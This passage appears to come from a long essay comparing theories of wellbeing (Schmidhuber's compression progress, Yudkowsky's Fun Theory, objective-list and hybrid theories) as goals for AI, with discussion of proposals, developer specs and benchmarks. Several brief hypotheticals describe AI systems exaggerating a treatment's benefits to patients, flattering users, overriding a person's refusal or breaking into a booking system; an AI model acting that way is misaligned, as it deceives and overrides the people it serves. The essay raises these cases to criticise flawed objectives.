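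*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) considers whether a defender could handle a similar example from Steve Rayhawk by making the formula ignore how long a program takes to run. The machine could then store a small sample of the encrypted data, together with a program that tries every key until one reproduces the sample. This program is about as short as one that contains the key, so revealing the key would not meaningfully improve compression. But no real machine could try all $2^{256}$ keys (roughly 1 followed by 77 zeros), and Schmidhuber designed his theory for agents with limited computing power.

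Schmidhuber also suggests counting running time, by adding one bit whenever it doubles. A program that searches for the key then needs about 256 bits for the sample and another 256 for the time, while a program that contains the key needs about 256 in all. The device's owner would still gain about 256 bits per key. (Looks puts the gain at only about the logarithm of the key's length, but this seems to leave out the sample that the program has to store.) A machine that could not find or run the search program would go on storing the noise in full, and would still gain nearly a million bits.

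Looks's other suggestion works better: weight the data by importance, so that progress in understanding faces or books counts and progress on encrypted zeros doesn't. This removes the reason to build the device, but somebody has to choose the weights, which requires knowing what people find worth learning. The formula was attractive because it seemed to make a list of those things unnecessary.

Curiosity may still be one good among several. In Schmidhuber's framework, an agent can add its curiosity reward to external rewards, such as the comfort of a hot bath on a cold day. Yudkowsky's device is a problem for a machine that maximizes compression progress alone or gives it enough weight to override everything else.

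### Fun Theory

Earlier in 2009, Yudkowsky had finished Fun Theory, a series of essays about what would make a future worth living in. *31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009) summarizes the series for novelists and futurists. He advised them to imagine an ordinary day some months after utopia arrives, because first impressions mislead. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he need never work again, but might be bored two months later.

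Making a video game easier doesn't always make it better, and Yudkowsky thought the same was true of life. Technology should remove drudgery and leave people with better problems, which become harder as the people become more capable. The problems should also teach them something, a quality he called *complex novelty*. A game level that differs only slightly in colour doesn't have it. People who become more intelligent will tire of old activities sooner, but they can take on challenges that they couldn't have understood before.

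What people do should also have lasting consequences. Yudkowsky thought that a series of excellent video games with no effect on one another would not make a life story. He wanted people to do things by their own strength, as hunter-gatherers did when they made their own bows and flutes, rather than press buttons that do everything for them. Even an unused button can do harm, because a challenge feels less real to someone who could skip it. A machine that maximized empowerment would count the button as one more option.

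Other people are among the most complicated things we deal with, and we feel a sympathy for them that we don't feel for a complicated machine. Yudkowsky therefore opposed giving people artificially perfect partners. A man with such a partner wouldn't have to understand somebody with wishes of her own, and he would lose much of what makes a relationship interesting.

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. Yudkowsky wanted novelty in what people do, make and find out, which lies between two levels where he accepted repetition. Breathing is repetitive, but it supports other activities, and nobody could avoid repeating it. Learning from evidence also stays the same from day to day, but it leads to endless different discoveries.

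Some readers doubted that this was the ordinary human kind of boredom. One pointed out that many people are happy to keep winning the same way for years, as long as the money and status keep coming. Another described players who enjoy the same racing game thousands of times, and asked why they should give up resources for other people's ever more complicated fun. A third answered that most real lives vary far more than a repeated game level, and that people would find a truly static life unbearable. The third reader is probably right, but the argument supports a much smaller need for novelty than Yudkowsky had in mind. He said he was describing how boredom ought to work in the long run, and that our present emotion probably works differently.

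### Values with many parts

An intelligent machine has to try new things to find better ways to reach its goal, but Yudkowsky argued that it would explore only while exploring helped, so it need not get bored. If its goal is to make paperclips, it will look for the best method and then use that method for as long as it can. If its goal is excitement, it may find the most exciting level of the most exciting game and play it forever. People want novelty for its own sake, even if evolution first gave them the desire because exploring was useful. A machine won't provide that novelty unless novelty is part of its goal.

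He made the same argument, in two parts, about other human values. The *complexity of value* thesis is that no short rule captures everything people care about. The *fragility of value* thesis is that leaving out even one important part could lose most of what makes the future good. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* says that the result need not look evil and might be "just a dull, boring loss".

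A critic in the forum discussion *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* objected that efficient machines do show boredom while they have a lot left to explore. The critic thought expanding through the galaxy would keep a machine exploring for a very long time. Another reader compared calling this boredom to saying that a machine feels hunger whenever it needs fuel. Even if the critic is right, the machine would look for whatever helped it expand, and nothing would make those discoveries interesting to people.

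Whether value is fragile depends on how its parts combine. Suppose a good life has ten parts, each scored from 0 to 10, and a machine brings nine of them to 10 but leaves novelty at 0. The life is worth 90 out of 100 if its value is the sum of the scores, but nothing if its value is the product. Yudkowsky's repeated game seems to support something closer to the product, because a million repetitions of one perfect hour do not seem a million times as good as the hour. A hedonist would add up the pleasure. One reader of the boredom essay said he saw no reason to refuse unending bliss once nobody else needed help.

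Some parts of human nature also seem worth dropping. In the discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a participant called Roko gave the example of our tendency to work hardest when we have an enemy to fear and hate. Evolution gave us this tendency too, but he thought most of his readers would gladly be rid of it. The complexity of human desires is therefore not a reason to keep all of them, and Fun Theory doesn't include a general test for which to keep.

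The argument is strongest against short formulas, such as compression progress and empowerment, and weaker against Hibbard. The same forum discussion includes a complaint that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, since even Hibbard had complex goals in mind when he wrote about keeping people happy. Hibbard's 2003 list of what makes people happy supports the complaint. If human values have too many parts to write down, that is a reason to have a machine learn them, as Hibbard wanted, though it may still learn them wrongly.

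### Games in a world without need

Fun Theory assumes that people will still have worthwhile problems after machines have solved the urgent ones. The philosopher Bernard Suits had already asked what those problems could be. In his 1978 dialogue *The Grasshopper*, he defined playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she accepts a rule against doing so because there would be no golf without the rule.

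Suits imagined a utopia in which mind-reading machines build a house for anyone who thinks of one. Nobody has to do anything to get something else, so people do only what they value for its own sake. He concluded that they would play games. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) describes bored Utopians who need something to do, and machines that respond by giving them a game.

People in Suits's utopia might have more than games. They could still listen to music, talk with friends or fall in love, none of which requires unnecessary obstacles as games do. *Are there really games in Utopia?* (Erspamer and Ridge, 2021) also finds a contradiction in the book. Suits says that games require inefficient methods, but by his definition of inefficiency, there might be no inefficient methods in utopia. For example, carrying a golf ball to the hole saves the golfer time and effort, but that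 matters less if she has unlimited amounts of both. A defender could answer that carrying the ball is still simpler than hitting it there, even when nothing is scarce.

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied the absorption people seek in games and difficult work, and called it *flow*. He interviewed people including climbers, chess players and surgeons, and later used experience sampling with pagers. In his account, flow comes most easily when a task is about as hard as a person can manage, while easier tasks bore people and harder ones make them anxious. This is good support for Yudkowsky's view that challenges should grow with ability. But a gambler can lose track of time at a slot machine as completely as a surgeon does during an operation, so absorption doesn't show that an activity is worth doing.

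In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) takes the question further than Suits did. He imagines that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well, and reach a condition he calls *post-instrumentality*, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, contrasts this with shallower utopias that abolish only work and scarcity, where a woman who wants to speak Portuguese still has to study it. In Bostrom's world, technology might give her the language directly, so even self-improvement would no longer require effort.

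People could also use technology to change human nature as much as they liked. Suits's Utopians turn to games because they are bored, but Bostrom's could remove their boredom instead. A hedonist would not object if they were just as happy afterwards, but Yudkowsky would think they had lost something important. He advised changing people's surroundings before altering their minds, and preferred small alterations to large ones.

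*Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a blog post, quotes a reviewer who complains that the book surveys possible answers but leaves the question of purpose open. Part of an answer may be that machines can't take over every purpose, however capable they are. If a woman wants her brother at her wedding, a robot can't take his place, even if it is more charming. Such purposes depend on what people want from one another. Yudkowsky told novelists that life would never become boringly easy while their characters could make things difficult for each other. It is less clear whether these purposes are enough to fill a life, particularly if people can also change what they want from each other.

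### Psychologically rich lives

Psychologists have asked people how much they want an interesting life. Oishi and Westgate (2022), in *A psychologically rich life*, define such a life by its variety of interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. They distinguish it from a happy life, which is comfortable and secure, and a meaningful one, which has purpose. According to Guideposts' *What Is Happiness to You?*, their research covered 3,728 people in nine countries. Scientific American gives the range of answers across countries when people could choose only one kind of life:

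| Life chosen | Lowest share in any country | Highest share in any country |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 49.7% | 69.9% |
| Meaningful | 14.2% | 38.5% |
| Psychologically rich | 6.7% (Singapore) | 16.8% (Germany) |

So at least 83% of people in every country preferred one of the other lives, and most people would not get their first choice if a machine made everyone's life as interesting as possible. But people who choose a happy life when they can have only one kind may still want a lot of variety in it.

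The researchers also asked people what they most regretted and how their lives would have been different without it. More than a quarter of the Americans said their lives would have been psychologically richer, according to Guideposts. Because the question was indirect, the answers may reveal a wish that people don't express when ranking their ideals. People may also overestimate how interesting their lives would have been otherwise. Quartz's *What does a good life look like* reports that the rich life was no more popular in wealthier or Western countries than elsewhere, which counts against the suspicion that only comfortable people want it.

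A system that recognizes emotions would have more trouble measuring this target than measuring satisfaction. Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, asked 435 American adults how often they had felt each of 100 emotions in the past month. A model based on the most informative emotions explained about 62% of the variation in life satisfaction but only 47% of the variation in psychological richness, or how interesting a life is. Emotions still reveal a good deal about both.

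### Rest, devotion and grief

Schmidhuber's formula gives no reward for an afternoon in a hammock. A defender of fun can say that rest prepares people for the next challenge and lets old pleasures recover, as strawberries do for someone who eats them every six months. But many people also value rest for itself. A former Bible student commented on *31 Laws of Fun* that the Gospels promise rest to the weary, which is what a peasant would want. Yudkowsky's warning about the third month still applies to a life of nothing but rest, though not to an old man who has worked for sixty years and now likes to sit and watch the sea.

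Devotion often involves repetition. Commenters on the boredom essay mentioned sexual fidelity and a musician who spends a lifetime on one Bach partita. Yudkowsky's view can accommodate both fairly well. The musician may keep finding new things in the partita, and a marriage can stay the same while what happens in it changes. A woman who cares for a husband with dementia is a harder case. Her days are alike, the work won't get more rewarding, and he may no longer know who she is. A machine whose target was her fun would find him a robot nurse and send her travelling. She might accept some help but still want to sit with him herself.

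Grief is even less like fun, but few people would want to feel nothing when a friend dies. Oishi and Cha found that people who reported grief more often tended to score higher on psychological richness, both among the 435 adults and in an earlier sample of 158 students. Among the students, the statistical method selected grief in about 90% of repeated analyses, but grief's estimated effect was close to zero. The study also doesn't establish that grief makes a life richer, because people with many close relationships may have both more interesting lives and more people to lose.

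There is a case for keeping grief even if it doesn't make life more interesting. A man who mourns his brother is responding to the loss of someone who mattered to him, and a treatment that made him cheerful the next morning would seem to take away part of that relationship. In one version of a better world, Yudkowsky would remove pain that is pointless or unbearable but leave room for other pain. A machine that maximized fun would have no reason to leave grief alone, because a mourner has little appetite for new challenges.

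### Fun in a virtual world

Yudkowsky listed completely realistic virtual worlds among the dangerous temptations that a good future should not keep offering people. A commenter objected that he seemed to assume nothing carries over from one virtual experience to the next. Players can learn from a game, discuss it afterwards, and compete or cooperate in it. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* describes groups in an online fantasy game whose members each had a role, pursued shared goals and took on unfamiliar roles when something went wrong. Anyone who disliked the group could leave and join another.

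The monsters in such a game are imaginary, but the players really coordinate their plans and can really let each other down. Chess players likewise don't mind that the king is only a piece of wood. In Nozick's experience machine, by contrast, a person only seems to write a poem or make a friend. The requirement that people do things for real therefore allows virtual worlds, but not ones where the machine controls the companions and has arranged the victory in advance.

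Schmidhuber's formula can't capture this distinction because it depends only on the patterns in what a person observes. A well-written puppet might be easier to learn from than a moody friend, and a designer who wanted to keep the reward high could introduce a new puppet whenever the player began to see through the last one.

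## Flourishing as a list of goods

*Objective-list theories* hold that several things are good for people in themselves, and that no single feeling or desire accounts for them. Friendship may be one of these goods, which could explain how a friend differs from a puppet that is fun to play with. Parfit defined these theories as holding that certain things are good or bad for us whether or not we want to have or avoid them.

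Philosophers who hold this view disagree about what belongs on the list. The legal philosopher John Finnis drew up a well-known one in 1980. *The Elements of Well-Being* (Hooker, 2015), *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher, 2013) and *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice, 2013) contain others.

| Author | Goods |
|---|---|
| Finnis | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion |
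| Hooker | Pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge, autonomy |
| Fletcher | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |
| Rice | Loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement, pleasure (given as examples) |

Only friendship, or something close to it, is on all four. Finnis leaves out pleasure, and Fletcher leaves out knowledge.

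A list gives a standard that stays the same when a person changes. Ruth's feelings and desires would come to suit whichever kind of writer her assistant made her, exacting or easygoing. But a good novel is a greater achievement than a mediocre one, whatever she thinks of it, so the assistant could not raise her score for achievement by lowering her standards.

A list can also explain why some fulfilled desires, such as the grass counter's, seem to do no good. Hooker's example is someone who wants, for its own sake, to turn on as many radios as possible.

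### Human nature and real opportunities

A bare list doesn't explain why these things are good for us. According to *perfectionism*, they are good because they develop or exercise what is best in human nature. Aristotle argued that the good of a thing depends on its characteristic activity. A good flute player, for example, is one who plays well. He thought the characteristic activity of human beings is using reason, so a good human life is one of using reason well, which requires virtues such as courage and justice. The philosopher Thomas Hurka developed a modern version of perfectionism in 1993. The theory can explain why solving a hard problem is better for someone than having the same pleasant feeling without solving anything.

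The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Aristotle's argument seems to confuse being a good human with having a life that is good for oneself. A ruthless man could agree that virtue makes someone an admirable human and still say that power would be better for him. The encyclopedia replies on Aristotle's behalf that his detailed portraits of virtuous and vicious lives independently support his conclusion. The portraits may well persuade a reader that the vicious man is missing something, but this support comes from judging the lives, not from the theory of human nature.

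Perfectionists have a harder time explaining why pain is bad, since a toothache is bad for a woman even if she reasons as well as ever. Perfectionism would also give little guidance to a machine that could alter human nature, because the machine would first have to determine which nature to perfect.

Amartya Sen's *capability approach* distinguishes *functionings*, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life, from *capabilities*, the functionings a person has a real chance to achieve. A man who is fasting and a man who is starving may eat equally little, but the first could choose to eat. Measuring income would also miss differences in what people can do, since a woman who uses a wheelchair may need more money than her neighbour to get around the same city.

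Measuring capabilities can therefore reveal deprivation that a satisfaction survey would miss. The labourer who is content with a shack still can't see a doctor or leave her job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and is now allowed to leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what those lives would be like. He formally has three options, but it is doubtful that he has a real choice between them.

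Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach with Sen, proposed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, emotional attachments and control over one's surroundings. She thinks a just society should bring everyone up to a threshold in each. Sen has declined to fix a list and prefers to leave the choice to public discussion. Either version improves on counting options in bits, because the freedom to leave a marriage adds far more to a person's central capabilities than a choice of a thousand breakfast cereals. But both versions concern what people are owed at least as much as how well their lives go. Someone who has every opportunity but never uses any may not have had a good life.

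### Three objections

A critic may ask why these goods are on the list and not others. Fletcher answers that every theory has to stop explaining somewhere. Hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for us, and desire theorists have the same trouble explaining why it's good for us to get what we want.

He also suggests testing a list by comparing two people whose lives contain the same goods in the same amounts, except that one has something extra, such as knowledge. If her life seems better, knowledge may belong on the list. The test is not conclusive, because something already on the list may explain the improvement. Fletcher suggests that knowledge seems good for people only when they have achieved something by finding it out or have used their minds well, so listing it separately could count the same good twice.

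This is a fair reply to hedonists, but it isn't enough for a machine. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening. Including "friendship" on a list doesn't settle whether the chatbot is his friend, and neither would training the machine on examples of human friends. A principle that explained why friendship is good for people could help settle the question, but a bare list doesn't contain one.

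Railton's worry about alienation is that something can hardly be good for someone who is indifferent to it. Fletcher designed his list with this in mind, so every good on it involves some positive attitude. Friends are fond of each other, for example, and nobody achieves anything without aiming at it. Someone who cares about nothing therefore has none of these goods. Fletcher adds that hedonism also faces this worry, because it implies that pleasure is good for an ascetic who fears that it will corrupt his soul.

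His reply works for his own list but not for every list. A student can know a great deal of chemistry and hate all of it, so Hooker and Rice need another answer if they count that knowledge as good for her. They could accept that it benefits her a little even though she hates it. People are sometimes glad decades later that they learned something they hated, so this isn't absurd, but it seems less convincing if she never changes her mind.

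The remaining objection is that a list encourages people to impose its goods on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that no theory of wellbeing has direct moral implications. Someone can think opera is better for people than television and still think it wrong to make anyone go. One can also put autonomy on the list, so that imposing another good on someone deprives them of autonomy.

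The first reply works for people, who usually have moral rules as well as views about what is good for others, but it doesn't protect anyone from a machine whose only instruction is to maximize the list. The second gives only partial protection. If forcing a man to exercise takes away 2 points of his autonomy and adds 5 points of health, a machine that adds up the goods will force him. To guarantee that the machine respects his refusal, autonomy would have to be a limit on what it may do, rather than one more good to weigh against the others. AI Safety Book raises the opposite worry that if autonomy and happiness decide whether any other good may count, it is unclear whether there is still a real variety of goods.

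### Goods that count only when enjoyed

*Hybrid* theories respond to alienation by requiring both something good and a positive attitude towards it. On this view, the student doesn't benefit from chemistry while she hates it. A patient on euphoride doesn't benefit from his pleasure either, because he enjoys nothing worth enjoying. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists several versions. Robert Adams holds that wellbeing consists in enjoying what is excellent, and Richard Kraut holds that it consists in loving things worth loving.

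Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, traces these theories to the philosopher G. E. Moore's principle of *organic unities*, by which a whole can be worth more or less than its parts would be worth separately. In the simplest version, the value of an activity is

$$W = P \times O,$$

where $P$ is how much the person enjoys it and $O$ is how worthwhile it is. If either is zero, the activity adds nothing to the person's life.

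The formula gives odd results outside the cases that inspired it. A headache has no worthwhile or worthless object, so $O$ is zero and, by the formula, the headache does no harm. If a man suffers ($P = -5$) over something bad ($O = -4$), the formula gives him a benefit of 20. A defender can restrict the formula to good things, but the theory then needs a second part to explain why pain is bad.

Many people would say that making a great discovery was good for a scientist even if she was too depressed to enjoy it. An idle pleasure also seems to be worth at least something. Both judgements favour counting enjoyment and achievement separately, perhaps with an extra benefit when they occur together.

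### How to combine the goods

Even a perfect list of goods would not determine what a machine should do, because most choices improve one good and worsen another. Suppose Clara scores 9 for achievement and 1 for friendship, while David scores 5 and 4. Who has the better life depends on how we combine the scores.

| Rule | Clara (9, 1) | David (5, 4) | What a machine would neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
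| Add the scores | 10 | 9 | Whichever good costs more to improve |
| Multiply the scores | 9 | 20 | Every other good, if one is stuck at zero |
| Take the lowest score | 1 | 4 | Everything except the lowest score |
| Count the goods that reach 3 | 1 | 2 | Improvements that don't cross the threshold |

Suppose a machine has 10 hours to spend on someone who starts with no achievement or friendship, and that a point of achievement takes one hour and a point of friendship takes two. If the machine maximizes the sum of the two scores, it will spend all 10 hours on achievement and leave the person friendless. If it maximizes their product, it will spend five hours on each, giving the person 5 points of achievement and 2.5 of friendship.

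Multiplying the scores therefore protects goods that are hard to provide, but it can lead a machine to neglect people who have permanently lost one. If a widower will never have another friend, his friendship score stays at zero and so does his total. Curing his arthritis would not raise it, so a machine with many people to help would treat somebody else.

Adding the scores can also make *wireheading*, in its older sense of stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly, count as an improvement. AI Safety Book presents a list of goods as an alternative to wireheading, but pleasure is on most lists. If an electrode adds 20 points of pleasure and destroys 15 points of friendship and achievement, the total rises by 5 points.

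The rules also require different kinds of measurement. Addition requires a common unit. If we scored friendship out of 100 instead of 10, Clara would have 19 points and David 45, although nothing about their lives had changed. Multiplication would still rank them the same way, but it requires a meaningful zero. If we added 12 to every score, Clara's product would be 273 and David's 272, putting Clara ahead. Scores from models trained on comparisons have no meaningful zero, so multiplying them would make little sense.

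Finnis thinks that the basic goods have no common measure. If so, a cautious machine could prefer one life to another only if the first life were at least as good in every respect and better in some. It could not rank Clara's and David's lives, and it would rarely be able to act. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon similarly doubted that any general theory could compare the elements of a good life, because so much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people do compare these elements, for instance when they decide whether to take a well-paid job far from friends and family.

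Researchers could estimate weights from such decisions, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did for income and a longer life. But the weights would then depend on what people want, including people who have learned to expect little, and the list would lose some of the independence from people's desires that made it attractive.

### Flourishing in proposals for AI

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI developers have focused too much on preventing harm. They compare this to psychology before researchers began to study wellbeing as well as mental illness. They want AI systems to actively support flourishing while remaining safe.

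Laukkonen and colleagues think a flourishing life involves pleasure, fulfilled desires, objective goods and virtue, so they don't choose between them. They also think preferences aren't a sufficient guide, since people's preferences change with their age, circumstances and technology, and often conflict with their longer-term good. What helps a child flourish may not help an adult. They therefore want systems that can represent several conceptions of a good life and reason about the trade-offs between them.

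To avoid paternalism, they distinguish guidance that a user has agreed to from guidance that somebody else imposes. One person might want an assistant that only follows instructions, while another might ask hers to hold her to her plan to learn Spanish. The distinction works well when people know what help they want, but it is less helpful for Ruth, who could agree today to an assistant that encourages her and gradually become someone who would agree to anything it suggested.

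Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, are more suspicious of preferences. They propose that an AI should aim at competence, meaning it solves the user's actual problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It could adapt to local values only within those limits. An assistant that broke into a restaurant's booking system would violate those limits even if the user was pleased.

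Kazeev and Phan describe a danger in aiming at good outcomes, which they call the "paternalism loophole". A patient who is overconfident in a treatment may be more likely to stick to it, so a system designed only to improve health would learn to exaggerate how well the treatment works. They propose making honesty a limit that no benefit can outweigh. Autonomy would need to be the same kind of limit to protect the man who refuses to exercise.

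Their limits rule out less than they hope. They cite an estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and they don't want an AI to endorse it just because many parents do. But they report that hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so an accurate, honest and lawful assistant could still help a parent who hits a child to get obedience. To rule this out, somebody has to decide that the child's health matters more than the parent's goal, which is a judgement about what is good for people.

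Both papers also depart from Yudkowsky's own 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which a machine does what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Laukkonen and colleagues doubt that everyone's wishes would converge, while Kazeev and Phan object that the proposal still uses what people want as its standard.

### What developers have published

Anthropic tells its Claude models, in a constitution published in January 2026, to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to depend on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection, but Anthropic also warns against moralizing and paternalism. Asking what people would endorse on reflection is closer to a theory of informed desires than to an objective list, because the answer depends on the person. On reflection, the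 easygoing Ruth might endorse her dependence even if the exacting Ruth might not.

OpenAI first published its rules, the Model Spec, in May 2024. They rank instructions from the company, from developers who build on its models and from users. In late 2025, OpenAI added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, a December 2025 update also added an instruction to "love humanity, be curious, be warm".

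The documents developers publish about their intentions are not evidence of how models behave. Laukkonen and colleagues think these documents should also specify which dimensions of wellbeing a model should support and how it should balance conflicting ideas of a good life. That would make the rules easier to test and criticize, but it would also commit the companies more openly to a particular view.

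### Testing models for flourishing

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, published in 2025, is an attempt to turn a list of goods into a score. The list covers character and virtue, close relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, mental and physical health, financial and material stability, and faith and spirituality. Twenty-eight language models answered 1,229 questions, and other language models judged the open-ended answers. The best models scored about 72 out of 100, and faith, character and meaning were among the weakest areas.

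The designers combined the seven scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the seventh root. A model with 80 in six areas and 10 in the seventh would score 59, whereas an ordinary average would give it 70. This keeps high scores in some areas from masking a serious weakness in another. It also sharply lowers the score of a model that offers little on faith. A religious user might welcome that penalty, while an atheist might find it irrelevant.

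Laukkonen and colleagues point out that the benchmark mostly tests single answers. A model can give excellent advice about friendship and still lead someone to stop seeing friends. They recommend following users over time to learn whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent. One measure would be whether users who complete a task with help can later do it alone.

Knowing about wellbeing is a more modest ability, and models already have much of it. In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten models explain 2,194 mental, physical and social concepts, once for the general public and once for experts. Two other language models graded the answers from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.72 for accuracy when writing for the public but 3.41 when writing for experts, and o4-mini fell from 4.73 to 3.72. Jiang and colleagues take the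 drop as a sign of more factual errors. Part of it may come from the grading, because the graders used definitions from Wikipedia and dictionaries, and a good explanation for experts can differ from these.

### Who chooses the list

The main political objection is that a few companies would decide what is good for everyone else. More than a billion people use AI systems directly each month, according to Laukkonen and colleagues, so a company's idea of a good life could influence far more people than any school or church. Users may not notice if a system gently favors ambition over contentment, or independence over duty to one's family, and then they couldn't object to it.

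Developers can't avoid the problem by only trying to prevent harm. Laukkonen and colleagues observe that few people object when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but a model may help run a factory farm more efficiently even though many people think this is seriously wrong. A company that merely gives users what they ask for has also made a choice, because its model will flatter users whenever they prefer flattery.

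Public consultation can make the choice more legitimate. Anthropic and OpenAI have both consulted the public, though each company still decided what to do with the answers. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to have about a thousand people draft principles for a model. The resulting model showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its Model Spec in response, but rejected some proposals as too risky.

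Laukkonen and colleagues would rather let many communities adapt models to their own values, and they contrast this with China, where the law requires AI services to follow the Communist Party's "core socialist values". But people within a community can disagree. A model adapted to a strict religious town might discourage a girl from going to university, and her parents might sincerely believe this helps her flourish. Nussbaum's list would count in the girl's favor, as would Laukkonen and colleagues' wish to protect people's ability to make their own choices. Either way, someone outside the town has decided that her freedom to choose matters more than the town's idea of a good life.
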